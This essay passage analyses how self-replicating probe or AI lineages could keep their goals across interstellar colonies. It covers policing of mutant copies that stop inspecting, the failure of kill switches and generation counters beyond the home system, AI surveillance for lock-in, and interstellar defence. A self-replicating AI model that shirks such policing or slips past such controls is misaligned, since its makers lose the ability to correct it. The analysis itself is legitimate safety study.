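Policing uses resources that could go to replication, so a mutant that stops patrolling and inspecting multiplies faster, even if it keeps every other goal. The faithful copies therefore have to remove these mutants as well as the more obvious ones.

Suppose that the removal rate is *d*<sub>0</sub> when every copy takes part, and falls in proportion as copies drop out. The remaining police can contain the shirkers only if their share of the population is greater than

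*s*/*d*<sub>0</sub>

With an *s* of 1 percent and a *d*<sub>0</sub> of 5 percent, the police must make up more than a fifth of the population. If *d*<sub>0</sub> is only 1.25 percent, they must make up more than four-fifths, so even a large faithful majority could lose control. Once the police's share falls below the threshold, shirkers spread, which slows removal further and speeds the decline.

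The police also have to be close enough to act. A colony founded by a single shirker has no police, even if 99 percent of the probes in the galaxy are faithful. Inspecting each probe before launch would prevent many such colonies. Neighbours could also refuse to share spare parts or navigation data with any probe that hasn't done its inspections, which would take fewer resources than attacking it.

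*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution that already dominates the economy and the military could afford policing. In the extreme case, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, and the paper expects the price to fall a great deal. It also expects AI systems to far outnumber people, so watching everyone would take only a small fraction of the economy. But a loyal AI might not understand what a much more capable system was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

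One purpose of the surveillance is to stop anyone from leaving to colonize empty space. This is sensible because a group that escapes could be thousands of light-years away before anyone caught up. But the surveillance doesn't help with a mutant that arises in a distant colony, unless that colony has loyal police of its own.

### Attacking a settled star

Finding a mutant colony helps little if nobody can defeat it. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge on war between galaxies. Invasion ships have to slow down when they arrive, so they must carry fuel for braking, which takes more energy to launch. Braking also points their exhaust at the defenders, who could see it for thousands of years. Slowing down with a magnetic sail would give off heat and be visible too.

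Braking between stars would be shorter but would still take a lot of fuel. If a ship arrives at a tenth of the speed of light and its exhaust leaves at half that speed, it needs about 6.4 tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship. A projectile meant to smash into its target needs no fuel for stopping, so it may be much easier to destroy a mutant colony than to capture it and restore its goals.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* says that defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces, unless there were a huge gap in technology, which it describes as unlikely between groups of human descendants. It also acknowledges that nobody has studied interstellar war seriously. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that no attack is certain to succeed completely. Habitats in the outer reaches of the system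 might survive, or colony ships might have left before the attack, and the survivors could retaliate.

If defence is this strong, mutant and faithful colonies can't easily conquer each other. The removal rate *d* for mutants falls to almost nothing once a mutant colony has built up its industry. The best time to act is therefore before launch or soon after landing, when the colony may be one small factory. Strong defence also makes it important to settle stars first, because a mutant at the frontier can take every empty star within reach.

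A colony whose goals have drifted might not need warships to spread those goals. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* notes that harmful ideas would be easier to spread by radio signals or self-copying software than by force. The paper predicts that defences against them will improve greatly. But colonies have to listen to one another to inspect one another, so policing also exposes them to persuasion by a drifted colony.

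### Bargaining between near-copies

Near-identical copies might prefer to bargain rather than fight. Suppose two equally strong colonies could go to war over a region, and the war would destroy a fifth of it and leave the rest to the winner. Each colony would get 40 percent of the region on average, so both would do better to take half each. Copies that think alike could also predict each other's offers fairly well without waiting centuries for a reply.

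This is a good reason to expect less fighting, but bargaining doesn't restore the original goal. In the example, half the region goes to the drifted colony's goal. A mutant that multiplies faster could also demand a larger share once it is stronger. A prediction based on similarity could fail if the mutation changed how the colony bargains, or if its latest messages are 1,000 years old.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* gives a different reason to expect conflict to decline. Aggression and favouring one's kin are products of natural selection, and the paper argues that beings who no longer evolve biologically would leave them behind. Yet it says that an AI trying to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one trying to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. This selection among goals would favour Locusts over Eudaimonians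 even if neither had an instinct for aggression.

### Ellery and Eiben's safeguards for the Moon

Ellery and Eiben designed safeguards for self-replicating machines on the Moon, where people on Earth could still intervene. They took the idea of layered defences from the Royal Navy, which learned in the Falklands War not to rely on a single defence against aircraft.

Two of the layers are kill switches. The machines need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so Earth would supply them as salt. Without the salt, the machines couldn't make silicone plastics or the magnets for one type of motor. They also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium for tool steel and vacuum tubes, and a depot at the lunar south pole would supply these from asteroid metal. Withholding either supply would stop further replication. Ellery and Eiben warn that the depots would become bottlenecks as the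 population grew, and that the salt switch wouldn't work even on Mars.

Other layers limit what the machines can learn and share. Their neural networks have fixed connection strengths, though analogue circuits may need some adjustment to correct for manufacturing variations. The machines can receive messages but not send them to one another, so they cannot pool their computing power. Ellery and Eiben also considered building every machine in one central factory, but rejected this because it would remove most of the benefit of self-replication.

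Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, concludes that error correction would suit an interstellar probe but kill switches would not. The paper also describes a way to limit the number of generations. Each machine has a row of blank memory cells and physically removes one before each round of copying. Its offspring inherit the shortened row. With 13 cells and two offspring per round, the population would stop growing at about 1.6 million.

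A second counter has to limit each round to two offspring. If it fails, a machine could keep making copies without using up another cell, which Ellery compares to cancer. As a backup, each machine would carry a computer virus that activates if the machine starts a third copy. The virus would change the neural networks so that they only output their own connection strengths. Setting all the strengths to zero would be simpler, but tiny metal whiskers might grow between the disconnected parts and join them again. The backup has to detect the third copy, so a fault that stops the counter from detecting it might affect the virus too.

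| Safeguard | On the Moon | Around another star |
|---|---|---|
| Salt from Earth | Earth can stop further copying | Fails, because Earth is too far away to supply it |
| Metals from one depot | The depot can stop further copying | Fails if probes can mine the metals themselves |
| Fixed connection strengths | Prevent learning | Still work, but the probe can't adapt |
| No sending of messages | Prevents pooling of computing power | Still works, but prevents remote inspection |
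| Generation limit | Caps the population | Works only if probes never need many replacements |
| Error correction | Prevents most copying errors | Still works |

A generation limit is hard to combine with a long-term goal. If each probe needs replacing every 10,000 years, a fleet that lasts a billion years needs a limit of about 100,000 generations. A limit that high would not stop a mutant that doubles its numbers each generation, since it would produce 100 billion descendants within 37 generations. Makers could avoid this by using separate counters for replacements and new colonies, but the probe would have to tell the two apart reliably.

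Ellery and Eiben also consider letting the machines learn and evolve while steering how they change. They doubt that anyone could steer this fully, and they think partial control is worse than none because it offers "an illusion of control where there is none". That seems too strong for safeguards in general, since a removal rate only slightly above *s* is enough to contain a mutant lineage. But the warning does apply to a fleet whose makers rely on kill switches that no longer work beyond the home system.

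### Hanson's doubts and Karnofsky's answer

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that even a government with complete control at home could keep its society stable for billions of years, because rivals could still attack it. Karnofsky (2021) discusses this criticism in *Weak point in "most important century"* and argues that advanced technology could remove most of the causes that have ended past regimes, including ageing, natural disasters and rulers' limited ability to monitor their subjects. Competition between societies seems to be the cause that technology is least likely to remove.

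Karnofsky gives three reasons why it might end anyway:

- The first group to develop advanced AI, even by a few months, might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and take control of Earth.
- The major powers might divide the galaxy among themselves and agree not to enter one another's territory.
- Space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

A single winner on Earth would remove the initial rivals, but new ones could arise if its own colonies drifted. A treaty would have to bind colonies thousands of light-years apart, so it would need local policing, just as the goal does. Easy defence is the most durable of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone's continued loyalty. But it would lock in whatever goals each colony had when it became strong enough to defend itself, including goals that had already drifted.

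Karnofsky is far from confident that stability will win. He adds that continued competition could also have a predictable result, since the most productive and aggressive beings might fill most of the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. Hanson's criticism describes a similar future, in which population grows until almost everyone must work nearly all the time to survive. A faithful lineage could avoid that future only if its colonies kept mutants rare enough that the lineage never had to match the mutants' growth rate.
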